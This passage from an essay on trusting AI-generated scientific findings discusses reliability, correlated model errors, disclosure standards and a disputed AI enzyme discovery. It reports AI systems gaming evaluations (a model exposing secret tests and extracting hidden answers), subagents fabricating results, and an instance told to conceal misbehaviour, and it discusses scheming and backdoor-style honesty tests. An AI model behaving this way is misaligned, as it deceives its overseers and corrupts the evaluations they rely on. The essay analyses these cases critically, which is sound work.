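| 11–15 | 980 of 1,000 | 2% |
| 16–20 | 940 of 1,000 | 6% |
| More than 20 | Nobody can calculate the answer | Unknown |

The system now predicts the shape of a molecule with 30 atoms. A sceptic who demands to know every step will reject this prediction, but also the predictions for tiny molecules, which chemists have checked, so the demand doesn't separate the safe cases from the doubtful ones.

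Computational reliabilism does better, but it isn't enough on its own. According to Durán and Formanek, a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one. The developer could report that the system is right 97% of the time and call a 30-atom molecule similar to those tested. But the error rate at least triples from each size group to the next. If it went on tripling, it would reach 18% for molecules of 21–25 atoms and 54% for those of 26–30. Both this projection and the claim that the rate will stay at 3% are extrapolations. Chemists also know that distant parts of a large molecule can affect each other in ways that can't be seen in small molecules. Agreement with a second AI system would add little evidence if its developers had trained it on the same small molecules.

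Duede's approach is to make the molecule and measure its shape. With an error rate of 54%, the system would be a poor authority but still an excellent guide, because it would pick the right shape out of an enormous number nearly half the time. If no laboratory can make the molecule, Duede's argument doesn't support accepting the prediction, and the chemists should treat it as a conjecture. In either case, they need the accuracy figures broken down by difficulty, since the overall 97% doesn't show the trend.

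### Whether stated reasons can be taken at face value

Language models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Researchers can read this text as an argument for the answer, in which case its origin doesn't matter because specialists can check each step. They can also read it as a report of what produced the answer, but that is safe only if the text is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually drove the model's output.

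Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers can repeat the test on any model. The ecologists could have told their system in one run that they expected fewer deer and in another that they expected more. If its conclusion had changed but its stated reasons had mentioned only the photographs, they would have known not to rely on those reasons.

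According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, products often show users a summary written by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing", instead of the model's own chain of thought.

The same paper makes a conceptual argument, with no new experiment, about how displayed reasoning affects readers. It claims that steps such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering" make a system look like something that thinks, and so like something readers could defer to. Whether they do depends on whether they also believe the system knows more than they do.

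The experiments it cites come mostly from medicine and fit this account. In a study of skin diagnoses, explanations from a language model made laypeople more likely to follow the AI system's advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. In another study, some participants saw explanations that contradicted established medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Faithful explanations may not solve this, because a model can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer and the reader may still accept that answer.

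The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. That may be wise for a doctor with ten minutes per patient, but it goes too far for research, where referees have time to check an argument in detail. They should credit only the parts of a model's stated reasons that pass that check.

### What the record of the work can reveal

A finished paper is a poor guide to how an AI system did the work. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from first idea to final paper. They invented a task that neither system's models could have encountered in training. The systems had to find the hidden rule that separates acceptable sequences of coloured shapes from unacceptable ones. The researchers then designed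 a test to expose each of four faults.

- *Choosing easy tests.* Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.
- *Using the test answers in training.* The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test cases wrong labels, so an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the answers. But in five of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The resulting papers sometimes failed to mention the switch.
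- *Reporting a flattering measure.* Neither system did this deliberately. Agent Laboratory's choice did depend on which of two equally good measures the instructions listed first.
- *Selecting results by their test scores.* The systems chose the best of five candidate projects. The researchers then swapped the test scores, so that the project with the worst results in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that project before the swap and chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1% to 10%.

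Choosing which method to report by its test score inflates results even if every reported number is correct. Suppose a system tries ten methods, each correct 70% of the time, and tests each on 100 fresh cases. Chance alone will spread the scores by several points, and the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. A paper that presents only that method will look sound, but readers can see the problem if they have a log of all ten runs.

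Luo and colleagues also measured how much such records help. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and had a language model look for it. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

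With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. In Goldman's terms, a flag multiplied the odds of a fault by only 47.0/44.3, or 1.06. With the logs and code, the factor rose to 2.6, which is a real improvement but not enough to prove a fault. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the projects flagged by the better-informed auditor would have it, so a person would have to follow up every flag.

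The experiment has limits. The auditor was a 2025 language model, and human referees or newer models might do better in both conditions. It was also given a description of the fault to look for, which a referee wouldn't have. When a fault rarely occurred naturally, the researchers planted it by hand and altered the logs to match, which may have made it easier or harder to spot than a real one. Still, some of these faults leave no trace in a paper, so no referee could find them there.

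An AI system can also report its work honestly and still do poor research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for the model and further money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on the conference's six-point scale. One agent's paper received a 2, "Reject", and the other a 1, "Strong Reject".

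The agents handled all the engineering without help, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. But the agents showed poor judgement. One agent's task was to find a way to warn users when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. It tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The other agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

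Logs are particularly useful for negative findings like this one. A negative finding is only as informative as the search behind it, and the log shows how long the agent searched and what it never tried. The logs also show that subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five, so the final papers contain no trace of them. Both agents' final reports cited the favourable verdict of the most lenient outside review tool, although the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance.

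Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar problems, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs of the still-unpublished study.

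### A minimum disclosure list

A community should demand less disclosure when it can check more of a finding directly. A Lean proof of a vetted statement needs little beyond its code, because the checkers can verify the proof. For a finding that the community can't check so easily, the list below is a reasonable minimum. It leaves out a full explanation of the model's inner workings, since no developer can yet provide one. Stated reasons are also optional, because a finding can be well supported without them.

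| What to disclose | The error it would expose |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, settings and dates of use | Relying on a record that a different version earned |
| The full instructions, and every human intervention | A result that depends on how someone worded or ordered the request, or credit to the system for a person's work |
| All the data, including anything left out, sampled or made up | A high score on an easier dataset than the paper describes |
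| The code and its raw output | Test answers that leaked into training, and ordinary programming mistakes |
| A log of every run, including discarded ones | Selecting the luckiest result, or claiming that something is impossible after a short search |
| The number of similar projects attempted, with their outcomes | Publishing one success out of many failures |
| Every review and internal check, favourable or not | Quoting only the most lenient reviewer |
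| Accuracy by type and difficulty of problem, and where this finding falls | Applying a good record on easy problems to a hard one |
| A way for others to run the system on new inputs | A weakness that the authors never tested for, such as missing deer at night |

The software should record the log automatically, because a summary the agent writes afterwards is open to the same doubts about faithfulness as its other stated reasons. Somebody must also screen the files before release, because they may contain patients' data or passwords. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agent saved an access token in its project files.

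Other researchers can lose access to the model behind a finding. Luo and colleagues could not test The AI Scientist v2 with its usual coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had withdrawn it, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Researchers whose finding depends on a commercial model should save the raw outputs and ask the developer how long that version will remain available.

Some developers will refuse to disclose this much, perhaps to protect a product. The community can then follow Duede's proposal and treat the system's output as a suggestion to test by methods the community controls. Until someone has tested it that way, the community has no good reason to accept the output as a finding.

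## Looking for shared errors and conflicts of interest

Researchers who doubt an AI system's answer often put the same question to a second system. Agreement between the two supports the answer only if the second system would probably have disagreed had the answer been wrong. Two systems trained on the same textbooks may repeat the same mistake, and a company that announces their agreement may profit from it. A good track record and complete logs don't rule out either problem, so a community has to look for both separately.

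### How many opinions ten models are worth

A second AI system usually adds more evidence than Goldman's follower, who adds none, but less than his independent expert, who adds a full second opinion. Statisticians describe where it falls in that range with r, the correlation between the two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose n equally good sources each estimate a quantity, such as the number of deer in a forest, and each source's error has variance σ². The error of their average then has variance

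$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

The average of m independent sources has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that the n sources are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

*The Universe of Universes* (2026) applies this formula to groups of language models. For ten models with r = 0.6, it gives 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

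| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the errors of every pair of sources have a correlation of r, the sources together provide no more evidence than 1/r independent sources would, however many there are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI systems that act as judges. Two sources with a correlation of 0.1 provide more evidence than any number of sources with a correlation of 0.6, so a laboratory usually gains more from one check of a different kind than from another fifty models.

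*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a simple model of how such a ceiling arises. On a given question, system j has a score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\;U + \sqrt{1-r}\;\xi_j$$

and gets the question wrong if the score falls below a threshold. U is the same for every system, while ξ is a separate random number for each. Polling more systems averages out the ξ terms but leaves U untouched. In the ecologists' deer study, darkness would be part of U, because most image-labelling systems probably find deer harder to see at night.

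### How alike the errors of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the study compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

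Using models from different companies helps only a little. On Helm, pairs from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered much more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13 points more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

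Part of the similarity between accurate models may come from faulty answer keys. Both leaderboards use questions from a test called MMLU, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, the comparison will count it as a shared mistake.

Later work suggests that faulty answer keys aren't the main cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of answers from different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 such answers are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the answer key, but removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. Models from the same family weren't noticeably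 more alike than models from different families. Asking one model repeatedly didn't help much either, because its answers varied independently around an average that was often wrong.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which. The formula for the effective number assumes equally good sources, but here the weaker models could outvote the best one.

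Agreement between models is still some evidence that their answer is correct. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. In the left column below, their errors are independent. In the right column, their errors correlate at 0.6, and when both are wrong they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on Helm.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 73.6% |
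| Both wrong | 4% | 13.6% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 10% |

A single model is wrong 20% of the time, and agreement from a second model cuts the risk of error in half. A researcher who assumed the models' errors were independent would think agreement had cut the risk to a tenth.

Shared errors also affect AI systems that grade other AI systems. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking the other models. The judge gave inflated marks to less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the same company. The judge also marked down more accurate models on questions it had got wrong. A laboratory that uses one language model to review another's findings should first test the reviewer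 on findings that the laboratory already knows to be true or false, including some false ones that the first model accepted as true.

These measurements come from exam questions and estimates, and the correlation may be higher or lower for research. A community can measure it by giving both systems a few hundred questions from its own field with known answers and counting how often both get the same question wrong.

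### People who check after seeing the answer

Consulting a human expert may lower the correlation between errors, since people and neural networks learn differently. However, the expert's opinion is independent only if she forms it before she sees the AI system's answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale used in breast cancer screening. The radiologists saw each image beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of these ratings were wrong.

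| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Least that their agreement multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.1 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.5 |

The last column applies Goldman's formula to these results, assuming that every wrong rating on those 12 images copied the suggestion. An inexperienced radiologist would then endorse a right suggestion 79.7% of the time and a wrong one 80.2% of the time, so her endorsement would provide no evidence that the suggestion was right. Some of the wrong ratings probably differed from the suggestion, in which case the true factors are somewhat higher. The experiment was small and took place outside normal clinical work. Still, even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the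 images that came with wrong suggestions.

Research groups can avoid much of this by having people make their own judgments before they see an existing result. One of the ecologists could have counted the deer in a sample of night photographs before she saw the system's labels. A second analyst can receive the data and the question without the first result. A referee can write down her main objections before she opens an AI-generated review. None of this works for a proof, because nobody can check a proof without reading it, but a proof kernel's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the accompanying paper is.

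Working blind doesn't remove every shared error. If a deer is so far from the camera that it looks like a grey smudge, the ecologist and the system may both miss it.

### Fewer topics and fewer rival approaches

Agreement between laboratories is also weaker evidence if they all use the same tools on the same data. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 4.6% narrower, though, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think this is because AI draws researchers towards problems that already have plenty of data.

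The study compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't, so some of the differences may have other causes. Much of its data also predates current language models, and 4.6% is a modest change. The study matters here because a community usually discovers a shared error when somebody approaches the problem another way, for example by fitting deer with radio collars instead of photographing them. Each scientist has a good personal reason to use the same AI tools as everyone else, because she will publish sooner. Funders who want independent confirmation may therefore have to pay for the slower method.

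### When the developer announces the discovery

An AI developer may build the system, choose the problem, run the search, do the laboratory work and write the announcement, whereas a drug company that sponsors a trial usually leaves the patients' treatment to doctors. A favourable result helps the developer sell the system and attract investors. This conflict of interest matters more for claims about how the system made a discovery, because the developer holds most of the evidence, than for a theorem that others can check in Lean. Even for a theorem, formal code doesn't settle every dispute about what a company has achieved, as the argument over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows.

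In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that the company told about 950 Claude agents to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

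One agent found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats in a virus that infects bacteria. The repeats were next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and another protein. The agent identified the resemblance to CRISPR and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Scientists in Anthropic's laboratory then found that the virus copies the repeats into a series of short RNAs. The company called the system ART.

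Anthropic disclosed some limits of the finding. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports the company's statement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Claude, the company said, appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system. Anthropic also said that nobody yet knows what ART does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that other scientists had not yet reviewed the preprint, and that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Yet on the day of the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the "preliminary" finding might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats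 "genuinely intriguing", but Anthropic itself released his remarks, and readers can't know whether it left out less favourable ones from other scientists.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times story, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he suspects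 that the company's system drew on this unpublished work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

These claims are mostly compatible. Anthropic's statement about earlier publications doesn't contradict a claim about unpublished drafts, and two teams can find the same thing separately. Mestre has an interest too, because scientific credit usually goes to whoever was first. It helps to sort the claims in Anthropic's announcement by who can check them.

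| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The repeats sit beside these two genes | Anyone with access to the DNA databases |
| The virus copies the repeats into short RNAs | Any laboratory able to repeat the experiment |
| Nobody had described the system before | Specialists, for published work only |
| Claude found it with only high-level direction | Anthropic, which holds the logs and the training data |
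| The system may be useful for editing genes | Nobody, until biologists know what it does |

Mestre's complaint doesn't cast doubt on the first two claims, and his results, if anything, support them. How strongly they do so depends on whether the two teams worked independently. If Claude had learned of the system from his drafts, its agreement with him would resemble that of Goldman's follower. Even if it hadn't, both teams could have been misled by a fault in the same experiment. The Insider reports that Mestre's group found the RNAs in data from the 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. Anthropic's own laboratory work is therefore a more independent check than Mestre's results.

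The fourth claim depends on Anthropic's word. An outside auditor could examine the log of the agent that noticed the repeats and search the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. Until someone does, biologists can use the finding about the virus without accepting the account of who or what discovered it.

### Incentives that come from training

AI systems don't worry about careers or mortgages, so Lange is right that they are free from this kind of social and economic pressure. But training rewards some outputs over others, which can bias a system whether or not it wants anything.

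One such bias is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reports sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested, and that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their own views. Those assistants are now old, but rewarding approval still encourages sycophancy. Sycophancy can also produce false agreement. If the ecologists tell ten models that they expect fewer deer near the road, their hint becomes a shared cause of error. They should leave their expectation out of the instructions.

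Training a system to score well creates a different bias. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

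| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as it normally does | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 but behind Claude Mythos. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own documentation.

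A track record therefore has to state how the testers looked for cheating and how they counted it. METR also thinks that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a low rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Cheating can also affect a single finding. For example, if a laboratory asks a system for a drug molecule that scores well in a simulation, the system may find one that exploits a bug in the simulation and would do nothing in a patient. The laboratory should judge the molecule by a test that the system couldn't see or influence, preferably an experiment.

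METR's position illustrates how hard it is to find an evaluator without ties to the developer. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change the post's conclusions or tone. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. The post is unflattering enough to suggest that OpenAI didn't use this power here. Readers still can't tell from published evaluations whether a developer has ever blocked another one.

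### AI research on AI safety

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, is the hardest case for deference when an AI system carries it out. Suppose a model develops a training method and reports that the method makes models like itself honest. If researchers accept this, they gain a reason to believe the model's reports, including this one. But a deceptive model might also report success, whether or not the method worked, so the report alone is poor evidence that the model is honest.

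Developers are already trying this kind of research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, examined whether language models could help align themselves. In the underlying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers hope this problem resembles the one people will face if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

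A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). The agents proposed training methods and data meant to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

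Anthropic says the agents found a fix for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model in simulated multi-turn conversations. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. For a model that originally scored 60 out of 100, that would mean final scores of 94 and 68. Anthropic says the agents achieved this through iterative testing, so some of their lead may come from the number of attempts rather than better ideas.

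The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating such work. People can judge the output, for example by reading the code, rerunning the training and testing the resulting model. They can also judge the process that produced it, for example by studying whether the system behaves as well on tasks they can't check as on tasks they can, or by examining its inner workings. Judging the output is enough when people can recognise a good result, but otherwise they have to rely more on judging the process.

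On an optimistic reading of the August study, people can judge its output. The finding is a recipe that any laboratory with a suitable model can follow, so it can measure the effect without trusting the agents. Tests on unseen benchmarks and larger models make it less likely that the agents only tuned their methods to the original scores. Carlsmith also points out that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work to improve the evaluations themselves, including methods for supervising AI systems, looking inside them and detecting deception. Each improvement could help people check the next piece of research.

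Even if every number in the study is correct, the models may not have become safe. A training method that lowers a deception score may make a model more honest, or it may teach the model to deceive only in ways that the benchmark misses. Results on unseen benchmarks don't settle this if those benchmarks miss the same kinds of deception. Petri relies on AI models to conduct conversations and judge answers, so the errors that Kim and colleagues found in AI judges could affect its scores too. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it supported the research and sells the model that carried it out.

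Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility of scheming, in which an AI system deliberately hides its aims in order to gain power later. A scheming system might do excellent work where people can measure it and secretly do worse where they can't. Having copies of a system check one another may not help. METR reports that OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected such behaviour, but said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A perfect score on any safety benchmark could likewise come from a safe model or from one that recognises the test.

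Once outside laboratories have reproduced the result, the optimistic reading supports accepting that a given method reduces certain measured failures in models of certain sizes. It doesn't support accepting that those models are honest in general, or that people can now believe what the automated researchers say about safety. To test for general honesty, people could train a model to deceive users only under a secret condition, then apply the agents' method without revealing that condition. If the model stops deceiving on the benchmarks but continues under the secret condition, the benchmark scores overstated the improvement.

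## Weighing the finding against expert opinion and the cost of error

Suppose an AI system reports that two common drugs are safe to take together, and a pharmacologist who has studied the same question concludes that they aren't. In blind tests on yes-or-no questions of this kind, the system was right 95% of the time and pharmacologists like her were right 70% of the time. The developer has disclosed its logs, and nobody has found a conflict of interest or a shared error that would explain the result. A trial would settle the question but take years. Before doctors prescribe the drugs together, the profession has to decide how much her disagreement should lower its confidence in the finding, and how confident it needs to be.

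### The argument for always following the better source

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski would tell the pharmacologist to give her own view no weight, provided the system really is an authority for her. The system's verdict would replace her own reasons. Zagzebski adapted this view, called preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption but explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver knows he is in a hurry, but if he accepts the law's authority, he doesn't weigh his hurry against the law. Likewise, the pharmacologist would remember why she thinks the drugs are dangerous but wouldn't use those reasons to decide what to believe.

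Raz's main argument concerns track records. If the system and the pharmacologist answer 1,000 questions independently, they will disagree on about 320, and the system will be right on 285 of those. If she overrides it in one disagreement out of five, with no way of telling which of its answers are wrong, she will correct about 7 errors and introduce about 57. Her accuracy will be 90%, which is better than her own 70% but worse than the 95% she would get by always following the system.

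Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information. That was true in the experiment, where people had no way to know when red was coming. But a pharmacologist may have relevant information, for example if she has treated patients who took both drugs.

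### Objections and replies

Zagzebski allows exceptions, such as the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills a day. Lackey asks how the patient could recognise the advice as absurd after setting aside everything else she knows about pills. The patient has to compare the advice with her other knowledge, which is what the total evidence view recommends. Lackey also points out that people can follow an authority every time without replacing their own reasons, by giving the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. She thinks people would do better still by following the authority except when they know, or are certain, that it is wrong.

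Hexsel replies in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople can seldom know that an expert is wrong, and are often certain of things that are false. This is a good objection to a policy of trusting one's certainty. The pharmacologist is right in only 35 of her 320 disagreements with the system, or 11%. An exception to deferring improves her accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements it covers. Her feeling of certainty could identify such disagreements, but she would have to check her past ones to find out.

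However, Hexsel limits his defence to laypeople facing experts who know far more than they do. The pharmacologist isn't a layperson, and neither are most scientists who evaluate a finding in their own field. They may be less accurate than the system on average but still have knowledge it lacks.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann's version of preemption allows for this. As Hexsel reconstructs their argument, a layperson has reason to believe that the authority has collected and assessed the evidence better than she could. Giving her own reading of that evidence any weight would be irrational, because it would move her away from a level of confidence that she has reason to think is more accurate than hers. But the argument doesn't apply to evidence that she has reason to think the authority ignored. If the pharmacologist has unpublished records of three patients who bled after taking both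 drugs, she may use them, but she may not give weight to her own rereading of the published trials that the system analysed.

Jäger doubts that people can usually assume an authority has considered their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who calculated a route at 9,500 feet while training as a pilot. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called it nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but could not tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the original plan. Users of an AI system are often in the same position, unless the logs show what the system read.

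Constantin and Grundmann also discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann agree that the layperson may trust his eyes, because looking is at least as good as the astronomer's methods on this question, which therefore falls outside her authority. Jäger replies that she would then lose her authority even if the layperson did see the comet, so confirming her prediction would discredit her. They disagree about how to define authority, but on either account a laboratory that can measure something well should believe its measurement over an AI system's prediction.

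Preemption is harder to defend when the expert and the authority agree. Suppose the pharmacologist had independently concluded that the combination was safe. Katherine Dormandy argues, in Jäger's summary, that an authority's verdict together with another good reason supports a claim better than the verdict alone. Defenders of preemption answer that this counts the same reason twice if the authority has already used it. This objection is fair if the pharmacologist and the system relied on the same trial, but not if she has evidence of her own. Dormandy's argument concerns reasons that support the authority's verdict, so it doesn't settle what to do when an expert's reasons conflict with that verdict.

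A source may also lie. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against experts who abuse their authority. One of her examples is a gynaecologist who assaulted patients. She argues that if he called the assault a standard procedure, preemption would oblige a patient to believe him. Hexsel answers that the patient can reason that he would say this whether or not it was true, so his word is no evidence. By the same reasoning, an AI model's reports about its own honesty are no evidence that it is honest.

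A finding isn't suspect just because it shocks experts. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* (2021) that some outrageous expert judgements are true, and that laypeople can reject other outrageous ones without giving up preemption. According to Jäger, Grundmann thinks laypeople can use three kinds of evidence to do this: disagreement from other authorities, a logical mistake in the argument, or an implication that is false in another field.

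### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange applies this debate to AI and sides with the total evidence view, in which users add a system's output to their own reasons. He turns this view into a rule that users should defer unless one of four grounds applies, in which case they should withhold or reconsider deference. Each ground resembles something a defender of preemption could already accept.

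| Lange's ground | In the drug example | The matching exception to preemption |
|---|---|---|
| The claim lies outside the validated domain | Developers tested the system on healthy adults, and the patients have kidney disease | An authority has authority only in its own domain |
| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | The system has repeatedly missed interactions with blood thinners | Users no longer have good reason to think it is an authority |
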